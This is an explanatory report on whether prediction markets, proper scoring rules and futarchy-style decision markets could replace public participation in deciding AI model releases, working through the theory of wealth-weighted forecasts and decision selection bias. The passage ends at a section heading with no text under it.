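# Can Paying for Accurate Forecasts Replace Public Legitimacy in Governing AI?

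## What is being proposed, and what it would replace

An incentivized accuracy mechanism is a rule for paying people according to how well their stated beliefs match a later outcome, or a score that participants later agree on. A bet on an election is a familiar example. Some economists and software developers want the resulting forecasts to settle what a government, a company or an online organisation does. Applied to artificial intelligence (AI), this would give people who risk money on their predictions a say, perhaps the final say, in how AI systems behave and whether companies deploy them. It competes with broad participation, in which people have a say because the decision affects them, whether or not they predict well.

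### One release, decided four ways

Suppose a company has trained a model that is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. Defenders would use it to repair systems, but it could also help attackers break into them. The company can release the model now or hold it back for a year. The risk is a serious incident, defined here as an AI-assisted attack that shuts down a hospital or a power grid for more than a day within the next twelve months.

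If the company decides, its executives read the safety tests, hear staff objections, weigh the risk against revenue and competitors' plans, and sign off on the release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) observe in *Who Can Say No?* that a release is the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which earlier incidents to classify as minor. Anyone who took over only the final decision would therefore be answering a question the company had already framed.

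A public vote would give every eligible person one ballot. Someone would first have to decide who is eligible (the company's customers, the citizens of one country, or everyone who might end up in that hospital). Most voters would have little reason to study the safety tests, since a single ballot almost never changes the result. A citizens' panel involves fewer people, who study the question more closely. Organisers draw perhaps a hundred people by lot so that the group resembles the population. Experts who disagree with one another brief the panel and take its questions. After some days of discussion, the panel recommends release or delay, which the company may or may not have promised to accept.

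In a decision market, traders buy and sell contracts on whether the incident will happen, and a rule fixed in advance turns the prices into a decision without anyone voting or making a recommendation.

### From a price to a decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the serious incident occurs within the year, and it trades at 8 cents. One can read that price as a probability of 8 percent. A trader who thinks the true chance is 12 percent expects to gain 4 cents per contract by buying, which pushes the price up. A trader who thinks it is 5 percent expects to gain by selling, which pushes the price down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances, so a trader with $100,000 can move it much further than a trader with $100, regardless of which of them knows more. The money a participant commits is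 called a stake, and giving beliefs influence in proportion to the money behind them is called wealth weighting.

Forecasters can be paid for accuracy without a market, through a proper scoring rule, which is a payment formula under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what they believe. A simple one pays 1 − (p − x)² dollars, where p is the reported probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the chance is q expects to receive 1 − q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p². The slope of that expression in p is 2(q − p), so the expected payment peaks at p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent earns 84 cents on average by reporting it, and just under 82 cents by reporting a reassuring 5 percent. This small difference encourages honesty only as long as the forecaster has nothing else to gain from the answer.

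A decision market is a pair of markets that forecast an outcome under each of two options. In the release case, traders in one market buy and sell the incident contract on the condition that the company releases the model, and traders in the other do so on the condition that it waits. Suppose the prices settle at 9 cents and 4 cents. The gap of 5 cents is the traders' estimate of the risk that release adds; the second price is above zero because other companies' models are also in circulation. If the company then waits, the operator cancels every trade in the release market and returns the money, while contracts in the other market pay according to what happens. A party with a large interest in the launch could try to trade the gap down, and theorists have tried to estimate how much that would cost.

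The price can also forecast a quantity instead of a probability. Vitalik Buterin (2014), in *An Introduction to Futarchy*, gives the example of a proposed bank bailout and two tokens that each pay $1 for every trillion dollars of gross domestic product (GDP) ten years later. Over two weeks of trading, the token conditional on the bailout averages $24.94, a forecast of $24.94 trillion in GDP, and the token conditional on no bailout averages $26.20, so the banks get no bailout.

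Buterin was explaining an idea from the economist Robin Hanson's *Futarchy*. Voters and their representatives would choose the goal by defining a measure of national welfare, and decision markets would choose the policy. A proposal would become law when market prices clearly indicated that it would raise the measure. Hanson complains that existing governments adopt policies that well-informed people could have told them were bad. He thinks putting those people in charge would not solve the problem, since they might serve themselves and would soon cease to be the relevant experts. In a market, anyone who sees that the current price is wrong can make money by trading on it at any time. As evidence, Hanson cites orange-juice futures that improved on government weather forecasts and betting markets that beat opinion polls on American elections. Those markets made successful forecasts but did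 not choose policies, and Hanson describes futarchy itself as untried.

Buterin doubted that nations would adopt futarchy soon and thought it better suited to decentralized autonomous organizations (DAOs), whose rules and treasuries run on blockchain software. Most DAOs today instead use token voting, which gives one vote per token rather than per person. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) call this method inherently plutocratic in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a survey of work that joins the two fields. A holder large enough to move a vote or a price alone is called a whale. Capture occurs when a whale or a coalition uses control of the decision for private gain. Token voting and decision markets both give wealthier people more weight, but a trader who backs the wrong forecast loses the stake, while a token holder who votes for a bad proposal loses only what the tokens lose in value, a loss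 shared with those who voted against it.

In *Resourced Authority*, Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026) apply related tools to AI and try to remove the influence of wealth. Under their design, people who benefit from a deployed AI agent can pay into an authorization market, and people it harms can pay into a halt market. Each side's influence is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If five supporters give 4 units each, their influence is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100. One objector who gives 36 units has an influence of 36, so the agent may run even though the objector paid more than the five supporters combined. The formula works only if each contributor is a separate person. If the objector split the same 36 units equally among nine false names, the objector's influence would be 324. Using false identities in this way is called a Sybil attack, and Chandra and colleagues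 assume that an outside identity system prevents it.

Chandra and colleagues propose a hybrid design in which contributions express what people stand to gain or lose, and a separate layer rewards accurate beliefs about the agent's conduct. An independently certified safety ceiling overrides any amount of support, and they exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm altogether because they consider a market inappropriate there. Whether the design could cover the release example depends on details such as whether the company can withdraw the model, which is possible if it runs on the company's own servers but not if its files have been published.

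### The right to decide, and acceptance of it

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others, which is different from making good decisions. A neighbour who would manage your savings better than you do still has no right to manage them. Perceived legitimacy is whether the people affected accept that a decision-maker has the right, which surveys and experiments can measure. Either can exist without the other. A deceived public may accept a ruler who has no right to rule, and many people may resent a court that is acting within its powers.

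Writers on AI use "legitimacy" for both. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) defines it as a widespread belief, among those subject to power, that its exercise is rightful, which this report calls perceived legitimacy. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) applies a normative standard instead. It rates an arrangement as strong if a deliberative legislative process authorised it and public reasons support it, and as failing if private actors exercise quasi-governmental authority without accountability to the people affected. If deciding on the release counts as that kind of authority, a company that decides alone probably fails the normative standard however popular its model is, though it could still have legitimacy in Abiri's sense.

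Abiri's main evidence that good performance does not secure public acceptance comes from social media. Platforms made it much easier for people to reach an audience, yet the public still asked why a handful of firms should set the rules of speech. The case is suggestive, but many people also disliked what the platforms did, so it is hard to tell whether they objected to the companies' authority or to the results.

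Research on the European Union distinguishes three possible sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from who has a say, throughput legitimacy from how fair and open the process is, and output legitimacy from how good the results are. *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020) used the same scheme to study how citizens perceive decisions made with AI.

The public vote does best on input in the release case. The citizens' panel has a weaker claim, based on its resemblance to the population. The market is open to anyone with money whom the law allows to trade, but traders can contribute only their estimates of risk. A hospital patient who agrees that the added risk is 5 percent, but thinks 5 percent is outrageous, cannot express that objection by trading. The market has an advantage on throughput because its rule is public and the same for everyone. However, it gives no reasons,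 so an objector cannot learn from a price of 9 cents why traders set it there. The market's strongest claim is on output, if it predicts incidents better than executives, voters or panels do.

Replacing participation with such a market therefore means claiming that good results can make up for giving the public little say. A related idea is epistocracy, in which people who know more rule or get extra political power. Philosophers dispute whether knowledge could ever give anyone a right to that power. Abiri doubts that process can make up for the public's limited say either. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's content decisions, may help justify how Meta moderates speech, but it does not justify Meta having that power.

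### Forecasts, values and mixed questions

How much better forecasts could help depends on the type of decision. Some questions about AI call for forecasts, such as whether a model will cause a serious incident within a year. The outcome will be known, so forecasters can be scored and paid for accuracy. Other questions are choices of value, such as whether a model should refuse to write a cruel joke about a religion. Forecasters can predict how many users will complain, but no later event will show whether the refusal was right, so a bet on that question could not be settled.

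The most contested decisions mix technical questions with questions about values. Allen and colleagues include here the threshold a model must meet before release, the choice of benchmarks, and the scope of safety testing. They think public input could be valuable in these decisions, but expect the technical content to limit how much control a community could exercise in practice. They leave low-level choices of model architecture to engineers, and think the question of which values a model should follow is well suited to community decision-making.

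The release decision combines a forecast with a judgement about how much harm matters. Let B be the benefit of releasing now, H the harm of a serious incident in the same units, and d the amount by which release raises the probability of such an incident. On a simple comparison of benefit and expected harm, the company should release if B is greater than d × H. The market supplies d, which is 0.05 at the prices above. Suppose everyone accepts that figure and sets B at 1. Someone who sets H at 10 gets an expected harm of 0.5 and favours release, while someone who sets it at 40 gets 2 and favours waiting. They agree on every forecast, so even a perfect market would not resolve their disagreement about how bad an incident would be.

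Under futarchy, voters or their representatives would address this by fixing the weights first, and the market would then forecast the combined score. The public would still take part in defining the goal. Buterin lists the objection that people may disagree about the measure as much as they now disagree about policies, and that lobbyists would turn their efforts to the measure. A carelessly chosen measure can also favour a disastrous policy. Buterin points out that if the goal were GDP per capita, a policy that killed everyone except the super-rich would win.

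### Who decides in 2026

AI companies make most of these decisions themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that different groups hold the power to build AI, the power to check it and the authority to stop it, and that no structure connects them. Companies build the systems, outside evaluators can inspect them and give warnings but can't stop them, and governments can regulate only within their borders.

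In the United States, the federal government has become more involved in decisions about releasing AI models. An executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. The order explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them, and on 26 June OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that the government is now licensing models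 in practice. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely in July, a White House official rejected that description, telling Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies."

The think tank is a critic of the administration, but OpenAI received its request two weeks after its rival had lost a product, which makes the word "voluntary" hard to accept. An elected government's involvement adds some input legitimacy but little throughput legitimacy, because the rules are secret. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that only a select group of companies would know the details, and the framework was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*. In November, California unveiled proposals for more public control, including emergency shutdowns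 and independent monitors for laboratories, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines*.

Neither broad participation nor markets have taken over any of this. Allen and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers have explored community governance of alignment, meaning the fit between a model's conduct and human values, but have not put it into practice. Anthropic and OpenAI have both supported public-input projects. According to the survey, the barriers include the lack of a strong incentive for companies to give up control of their models and the difficulty of combining the values of very different people. Stake does carry weight in some decentralised projects, such as Bittensor, a network whose governance uses token-weighted voting. There is no public report of a major laboratory letting a stake-weighted market decide a release. A laboratory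 might consult forecasts internally without announcing it, but its executives would still make the decision.

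## Theory: when weighting forecasts by wealth tracks knowledge

Mathematical theorems support the idea that money should decide whose forecast counts. Under certain assumptions about traders, a market gives more weight to the people who know more, and nobody has to pick them out beforehand. Finding out whether the people betting on an AI release would meet those assumptions requires experiments and trading records.

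### Paying one forecaster to be honest

Under the quadratic rule introduced earlier, a forecaster who believes the chance is q but reports p expects to earn (p − q)² dollars less than by reporting q, so forecasters expect to earn the most when they report what they believe.

The logarithmic rule pays ln p if the event happens and ln(1 − p) if it does not. Both logarithms are negative, so the forecaster usually also receives a fixed fee. The expected payment, leaving out the fee, is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p). Its slope in p is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p)/(p(1 − p)). The slope is positive when the report p is below the belief q and negative when it is above, so the expected payment is again highest when the forecaster reports q.

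Other rules look just as reasonable but fail to reward honest reports. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the report and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance is 20 percent expects to lose 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32 by reporting 20 percent, but only 0.20 by reporting zero. A teaching note, *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026), sets as an exercise the general result that the best report under this rule is 0 for any chance below one half and 1 for any chance above it. An operator who used this rule to ask about AI incidents would be paying forecasters to report a modest risk as zero.

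Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Glenn Brier with the quadratic rule, which he devised in 1950 so that a dishonest forecaster could not "play" the score. It is one of infinitely many proper rules, since Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, prove that each convex function (one whose graph curves upward) generates one. They also warn that rescaling a forecaster's score against a reference forecast, a common adjustment, generally makes a proper rule improper.

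Someone has to choose among the many proper rules, and Waghmare and Ziegel note that two of them can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. The rules can differ greatly in how they penalize errors about rare disasters. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of a serious incident is 1 in 1,000 but reports 1 in 100,000. The quadratic rule reduces the forecaster's expected payment by about a ten-thousandth of a cent. The logarithmic rule, on the same dollar scale, reduces it by about a third of a cent, more than 3,000 times as much. Choosing a rule therefore involves a value judgement, made before any forecasting starts, about which mistakes should be penalized most.

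### How a market learns whom to trust

A scoring rule scores each forecaster separately and doesn't determine whose forecast to use. In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) study a market in which traders' wealth determines how much each forecast counts. The traders follow the Kelly criterion, a betting rule that maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. If the price is m, a trader who thinks the event has probability p, with p above m, spends a fraction (p − m)/(1 − m) of their wealth on contracts that bet on it. A trader whose p is below m spends a fraction (m − p)/m on contracts that bet against it. The two sides balance only when the price equals the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth.

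Suppose A has $900 and believes an event has a 30 percent chance, while B has $100 and believes 80 percent. The price is 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 80, or 35 percent. At 35 cents, B spends $69.23 and gets about 198 contracts. A spends $128.57 on the other side at 65 cents and also gets about 198, so their bets match. If the event happens, B's contracts pay $1 each, leaving B with about $229 and A with about $771.

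Suppose an onlooker who never trades starts out 90 percent confident that A is right and 10 percent confident that B is. The event had a 30 percent chance if A was right and an 80 percent chance if B was. After the event happens, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating confidence on evidence, raises the onlooker's confidence in B to 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.35, or 22.9 percent. B's share of the money is now also 22.9 percent. The two figures match because, when an event happens, each Kelly bettor's wealth changes by the factor p/m, and Bayes' rule multiplies confidence by the same factor.

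If A and B keep their opinions, the price of the next contract of the same kind will still move toward the better forecaster's estimate, to 41 cents. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated this with 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed beliefs, chosen at random between 0 and 1. Over 150 rounds, the price closely followed the frequency with which the event had occurred.

They also prove a guarantee. Let L be the market's total penalty under the logarithmic rule over a series of questions, and let Lᵢ be the total for trader i, who starts with a share wᵢ of the money. Then

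L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

For B, who starts with a tenth of the money, the extra term is 2.3, so the market can fall behind B by at most 2.3 over the whole series, however long it runs. The inequality holds for every trader, including the best one, and for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen to make the market do badly.

This is probably the best argument for wealth weighting, because no committee has to certify experts, and someone with little money and good judgement will gain influence over time. The guarantee is only useful over a long series of questions, however. Spread over 1,000 questions, 2.3 is negligible, but over ten it is 0.23 per question, a third of the 0.69 penalty for someone who knows nothing and always answers 50 percent. Major AI releases come a few at a time, and a forecaster who was right about one may know little about the next.

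### Money from outside

After winning the bet, B holds 22.9 percent of the money. Suppose A now deposits another $9,000, from a salary or the sale of a house.

| | A's money | B's money | B's share | Price of the next contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | $900 | $100 | 10% | 35 cents |
| After the event happens | $771 | $229 | 22.9% | 41 cents |
| After A deposits $9,000 | $9,771 | $229 | 2.3% | 31 cents |

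The deposit more than cancels the effect of B's better forecast, leaving the price further from B's belief than it was before the event that B had rated likely and A had not. B would need three more such successes in a row to recover the lost share.

The proof of the guarantee relies on the total amount of money staying fixed, which limits how much any trader can end up with. If deposits multiply the total by ten, the guarantee weakens by ln 10, or about 2.3, for everyone who did not deposit. Wealth is therefore evidence of forecasting skill only if its owner earned it by forecasting. A fortune made by selling cloud computing probably does not reflect skill at estimating how often hospitals will lose power. An operator could restore the guarantee by giving each person the same starting balance and refusing deposits, but it would then face the Sybil problem again, because it would have to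 stop people from opening several accounts.

Money won inside the market is also an imperfect measure of knowledge. If A is right that the event has a 30 percent chance, B still has a 30 percent chance of more than doubling their money. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Bouchaud and Farmer in which traders go on disagreeing, a few bold bets pay off hugely, and wealth becomes so concentrated that the price no longer reflects the true probability. The Kelly guarantee can still hold in this case, because it limits only the market's total error over a series, and the price can be wrong on any given day.

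Even without luck, traders' profits do not always reflect the accuracy of their forecasts. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true chance of 60 percent and a price of 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 90 percent is three times as far from the truth as the price is, but still profits on average by paying 50 cents for a contract worth 60. In another example, with three possible outcomes, a Kelly bettor beats the market on the quadratic score but loses an average of 28 cents on each dollar staked. This happens because Kelly betting rewards accuracy as measured by the logarithmic rule, on which this bettor did worse than the market.

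Gu and colleagues prove that for each proper scoring rule there is a matching way to bet that turns better forecasts into expected profit, provided the market is liquid enough. For the quadratic rule, the trader buys contracts in proportion to the gap between their probability estimate and the price. A good forecaster can therefore get rich, but only if they also know how to bet, so trading profits measure both skills.

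### Votes weighted by competence

Voting also has a theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a group choosing between two options, one of which is correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, that chance is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, then the majority's chance of error shrinks toward zero as the group grows. Three voters who are each right 60 percent of the time produce a correct majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 64.8 percent. Strnad (2025), in *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance*, calculates that 3,000 voters who are each right 52.5 percent of the time will produce a correct majority 99.7 percent of the time.

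If voters differ in competence, equal votes are no longer ideal. Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for a voter who is right with probability c is the log odds, ln(c/(1 − c)). The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time is four times as likely to vote for an option if it is correct as if it is wrong. When votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights. A voter who is right half the time gets zero weight, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight.

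In *Condorcet Markets*, Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi (2023) connect these weights to markets. In one example, a voter who is right 80 percent of the time favours option X, and three voters who are right 60 percent of the time favour Y. A simple majority picks Y. The log-odds weights are 1.39 for the first voter and 1.22 for the other three combined, so the ideal weighted vote picks X. If the four trade as Kelly bettors with equal money, they assign X probabilities of 80, 40, 40 and 40 percent, and the price of X is the average, 50 cents.

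They prove that a Kelly market of this kind always agrees with a vote in which each person's weight is their competence minus one half. A tax on payouts brings the weights closer to log odds, but they match only in the limit, as the tax grows without bound and the bets shrink to zero. The operator doesn't need to know how competent anyone is, because traders reveal it by how much they bet. But the proof assumes that every trader has the same amount of money. If one of the three weaker traders has $2 and the others have $1, the price of X drops to 48 cents and the market picks Y.

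Independence is the most fragile assumption behind the voting results. A secret ballot does not secure it, because people who never talk to each other still share evidence, language and habits of thought (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Jury Theorems*). Strnad shows how much this can matter by adding to the 3,000 voters one better voter, who is right 73 percent of the time. If the 3,000 all rely on the same internet post, they provide no more information than a single voter. The ideal rule would then follow the better voter, but a rule that still counts the 3,000 as separate sources follows the post and is right 52.5 percent of the time. Under that rule, eleven voters relying on the post are enough to outweigh the better voter.

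Strnad suggests that AI agents could bet exactly as *Condorcet Markets* requires, which people are unlikely to do, and that giving each agent different sources might reduce their overlap. Agents built on the same model would presumably still share many of its mistakes.

The Kelly guarantee has the advantage of not requiring independence, but it ensures only that the market will nearly match its best single trader, whereas Condorcet's majority can be far more accurate than any of its members. Suppose the original 3,000 independent voters became Kelly bettors with equal money and did not learn from the price. Typically, about 52.5 percent of them would believe the correct answer has a 52.5 percent chance, and the rest would give it 47.5 percent. The price of a contract on the correct answer would be around 50.1 cents. That price would favour the right option, but it would be almost useless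 as a probability because the combined evidence is much stronger than any trader realises. It would be badly misleading in the release decision, where the probability has to be multiplied by the harm.

Jury theorems also assume that all the voters want the group to find the correct answer. Markets can work without this assumption. A trader who cares only about profit can still help make the price accurate, as long as the profit comes only from the trade. When the price decides the outcome, traders may also profit from the outcome itself. Both approaches need a correct answer that exists before anyone votes or bets. In the release case, the added risk of an incident meets this requirement. The severity of an incident meets it only if there is a moral fact about how bad the incident would be, which philosophers dispute.

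Equal weights can do surprisingly well when nobody knows who is competent. Beygelzimer and colleagues mention an online sports-forecasting contest in which the unweighted average of the forecasts beat 99.7 percent of the participants. This result counts against the view that good forecasts require giving some people more influence than others, though sports fans who enter a forecasting contest are not a random sample of the public.

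### What a price reveals about beliefs

Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, questioned whether a price should be read as a probability. In his model, traders care only about expected profit, so each spends their whole budget on whichever side looks underpriced. At price m, a dollar buys 1/m contracts on the event or 1/(1 − m) against it. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the two sides balance when a fraction m of the traders think the chance is above m. The average belief can then be anywhere between m² and 2m − m². In 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein losing power by the following June traded at 75 cents. On Manski's assumptions, three quarters of the traders put the chance above 75 percent, and the average belief among all traders was between 56 and 94 percent.

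The same formula applies to the release example, where the incident contract trades at 9 cents if the company releases the model and 4 cents if it waits. Traders' average estimate of the chance of an incident could be anywhere from 0.8 to 17.2 percent in the first market and from 0.2 to 7.8 percent in the second. Because these ranges overlap, traders could believe, on average, that release reduces the risk, even though the prices seem to show it adding 5 points.

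Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied to Manski that traders wholly indifferent to risk are an extreme case. If traders have Kelly preferences and budgets unrelated to their beliefs, the price equals their average belief exactly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other attitudes to risk, and when beliefs were spread over ten percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the average. *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, another reply to Manski, likewise attributes the puzzle to risk aversion and the spread of beliefs.

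This mostly answers the objection for a contract priced near 50 cents on a question where people roughly agree. It is less reassuring for AI. Wolfers and Zitzewitz found larger gaps between the price and the average belief when beliefs varied widely and when prices were close to zero or one dollar, and a contract on a rare AI disaster would probably meet both conditions. Very cautious traders push the price toward the extremes, which would make a rare risk look smaller, while bolder traders push it toward 50 cents.

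Risk aversion also distorts the forecasts people report under scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, a report of 50 percent earns 75 cents whatever happens, so a forecaster who dislikes risk has a reason to move every report toward 50 percent.

Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) offers a different reply. The price doesn't need to equal the average belief as long as it predicts well, and Manski had not shown that any other method predicts better. This seems right as a defence of markets as forecasting tools, but it doesn't support the claim that the price represents the views of the people in the market, let alone those outside it. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) makes the point formally. The price averages the beliefs of those who choose to trade, weighted by their money, and either the choice to trade or the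 weighting can move it away from the population's view.

Instead of weighting forecasts by wealth, Manski proposed asking a random sample of people for their probabilities and paying them by a proper scoring rule. Everyone would have the same chance of selection, and careful answers would still earn more. The results would also show how much people disagree, which a market price does not show. However, most people in a random sample would know very little about AI safety tests.

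### Questions that resolve late or never

All of these results depend on the outcome becoming known reasonably soon. Suppose a contract pays $1 if some AI disaster happens within ten years. It trades at 10 cents, and a well-informed trader thinks the true chance is 8 percent. To bet against the disaster, the trader must put up 90 cents for a decade to gain 2 cents on average. In a bank at 5 percent interest, that 90 cents would earn about 57 cents. The trader therefore doesn't bet, and the price stays too high. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) examines one remedy, paying interest on the money that traders commit.

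Interest would not make wealth track knowledge any sooner. Money moves toward better forecasters only when questions resolve, so in a market of ten-year questions, none would move for ten years. Operators can ask about nearer events, such as next year's incident count, but then someone has to judge how good a proxy the nearer event is for the distant one. And a contract on a catastrophe that destroys the financial system will never pay the people who predicted it.

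Some questions never resolve. For example, whether a model's answer was harmful may depend on a judgement that no later event confirms. Peer-prediction schemes are designed to reward honesty in such cases by comparing people's reports. The simplest version pays two raters if they agree, but this can reward dishonesty. Suppose 10 percent of a model's answers are harmful, and each rater independently judges an answer correctly 80 percent of the time. A rater who thinks an answer is harmful should expect the other rater to agree only 38 percent of the time, because harmful answers are rare and mistakes are common. The rater is more likely to be paid for saying "harmless", so the scheme rewards people for suppressing the observations that the operator wants.

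A more sophisticated version treats each report as a forecast of the other rater's report and pays for it using a proper scoring rule. A report of "harmful" counts as a forecast that the other rater has a 38 percent chance of saying "harmful", and a report of "harmless" lowers that chance to 22 percent. If the other rater is honest, a rater now earns the most on average by being honest too. Under the quadratic rule, two honest raters earn about 81 cents each on average, but two raters who agree to say "harmless" every time, without reading anything, earn 95 cents each.

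An operator can deal with that trick by rewarding agreement on the same answer and subtracting agreement across different answers, so that a constant report earns nothing. Raters can still coordinate on something real but irrelevant, such as the answer's length. Honest raters who share a prejudice will also agree, and the scheme will pay them for it. If the scheme weights agreement by stake, as some blockchain networks do, the largest holders can set the answer everyone else has to match. Without an outcome to check against, paying for agreement can at best reveal what the raters have in common, and the operator needs some other way to establish whether that is knowledge.

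## Theory: what changes when the forecast makes the decision

Settling bets in a market shows which traders to trust. When people also use the market's prices to choose between two options, only the bets on the chosen option can be settled, because nobody finds out what the other option would have led to. This makes the prices harder to interpret and gives people with a stake in the decision a cheap way to influence it.

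### How a decision market settles

Suppose that in the release decision, where the two incident contracts trade at 9 and 4 cents, the company promises to release the model if the gap, averaged over the last week of trading, is no more than 6 cents. A trader who thinks release carries a 15 percent risk of a serious incident buys 1,000 contracts in the release market for $90 (ignoring the effect of the purchase on the price). At the end of the week, the operator averages the prices and the company follows the rule. If the company releases the model, the contracts stay open for the year and pay $1,000 in total after a serious incident and nothing otherwise, so the trader expects to make $60. If the company waits, the operator refunds the $90.

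The operator returns the money because it has no outcome on which to settle the release contracts. It could settle them on what happened while the model stayed on the company's servers, but the other market already covers that outcome. It could ask a panel what would have happened if the model had been released, but then traders would be forecasting the panel's answer.

Because trades are refunded if the company waits, the trader can profit from a warning only if the release goes ahead anyway. If the trader convinces everyone else, the release price rises to 15 cents and the gap grows to 11 cents, so the company waits and the trader earns nothing.

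### Correlation and cause

Release contracts pay only if the company releases, so traders price them by estimating how likely an incident is in the cases where it does. But the company needs to know how much risk the release itself would add.

The risk of releasing a model, given what traders know, can differ greatly from the risk given that the company chooses to release it. Suppose the model is equally likely to be sound or flawed. Releasing a sound model carries a 5 percent risk of an incident, releasing a flawed one carries a 25 percent risk, and waiting carries a 4 percent risk either way. Given what traders know, release would carry a 15 percent risk, 11 points more than waiting. But the company will finish its own tests after trading ends, and traders expect it to release a sound model 90 percent of the time and a flawed one 10 percent of the time. Nine out of ten releases would then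 involve a sound model, so the right price for the release contract is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 25, or 7 cents, only 3 cents more than the price of the waiting contract.

The traders are right, and anyone who paid 15 cents would lose money on average. But it would be dangerous to treat the small gap as a reason to skip the tests, since the gap is small only because traders expect the company to run them.

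The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares such prices to observational studies in medicine. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 percent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke, and randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps only a little. An earlier post, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (2015), makes the same point with an election. A candidate's victory and a nuclear attack can be correlated because both depend on who leads North Korea, even if the victory does not cause the attack.

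Dynomight argues that the problem would remain even if the company had to follow the prices, so that private tests no longer influenced the decision. Suppose coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time, while coin B is a trick coin with a 59 percent chance of always landing heads and a 41 percent chance of always landing tails. The operator will flip whichever coin has the higher price and refund the bets on the other. A is the better choice, but traders who expect the truth about B to come out before the market closes will pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and they will win, and if it always lands tails, its price will collapse, the operator will flip A, and they will get their money back. Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market, and according to Dynomight everyone bid B far above A.

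A commenter on Dynomight's post objected that the argument weakens when an option is close to winning, because someone whose bid triggers the coin flip can no longer count on a refund. The prices of unlikely options may therefore be unreliable even though the top-ranked option is still the best one. In Bailey's version, the prices had become accurate by the time the market closed, after the operator had revealed what B was.

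Dynomight answered with a version in which the market can close without warning. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that it closes on the spot and a 1 in 30 chance that the truth about B comes out. Let x be the price of B before either happens. If the close comes first, a contract on B pays 59 cents on average. If the news comes first, the contract pays $1 with probability 0.59 and refunds x with probability 0.41. For traders who care only about average profit,

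x = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41x),

which gives x = 0.74. If the market closes early, B is trading at 74 cents against 60 for A, and the operator flips the worse coin. This mistake costs only one percentage point, but the same equation puts B ahead of A whenever B's chance of being the heads coin is above 43 percent.

### Hanson's replies

Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, accepts that the prices in both coin examples are badly biased. He says he has known about the problem since 1999 and calls it decision selection bias. It arises only when traders set a price, new information comes out afterwards, and someone then uses that information to decide. To avoid that order, he advises the operator to announce the moment of decision just before it comes and to let people with access to the decision-maker's information trade, so that the price already reflects what they know. If the right moment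 is uncertain, the market can include a third option, to wait and decide later.

He also thinks the bias seldom matters. In *Decision Selection Bias* he describes a case where a market advises a company to keep a chief executive it should dismiss, then varies the assumptions and finds that the advice is usually sound.

Hanson's diagnosis seems right, and a third option suits the release decision well, since the company could release the model now, hold it for a year or ask again next month. His advice about insiders is harder to apply. The company's staff know the most about the model's flaws, but many of them own shares that would gain value from a successful launch. If they could trade, the market price would reflect both their knowledge and their financial interest in the decision.

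Dynomight doubts that any adjustment to the payouts could solve the problem instead, and offers a proof. Two traders might agree about everything that would happen if the market approved an option, but disagree about what it would do in the cases where the market rejects it, and so disagree about its overall effect. Because both get a refund when the market rejects the option, they expect the same profit from every possible bet, and no payout formula can make them bet differently. Dynomight still wants more conditional markets, as one piece of evidence to treat sceptically.

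### Deciding at random

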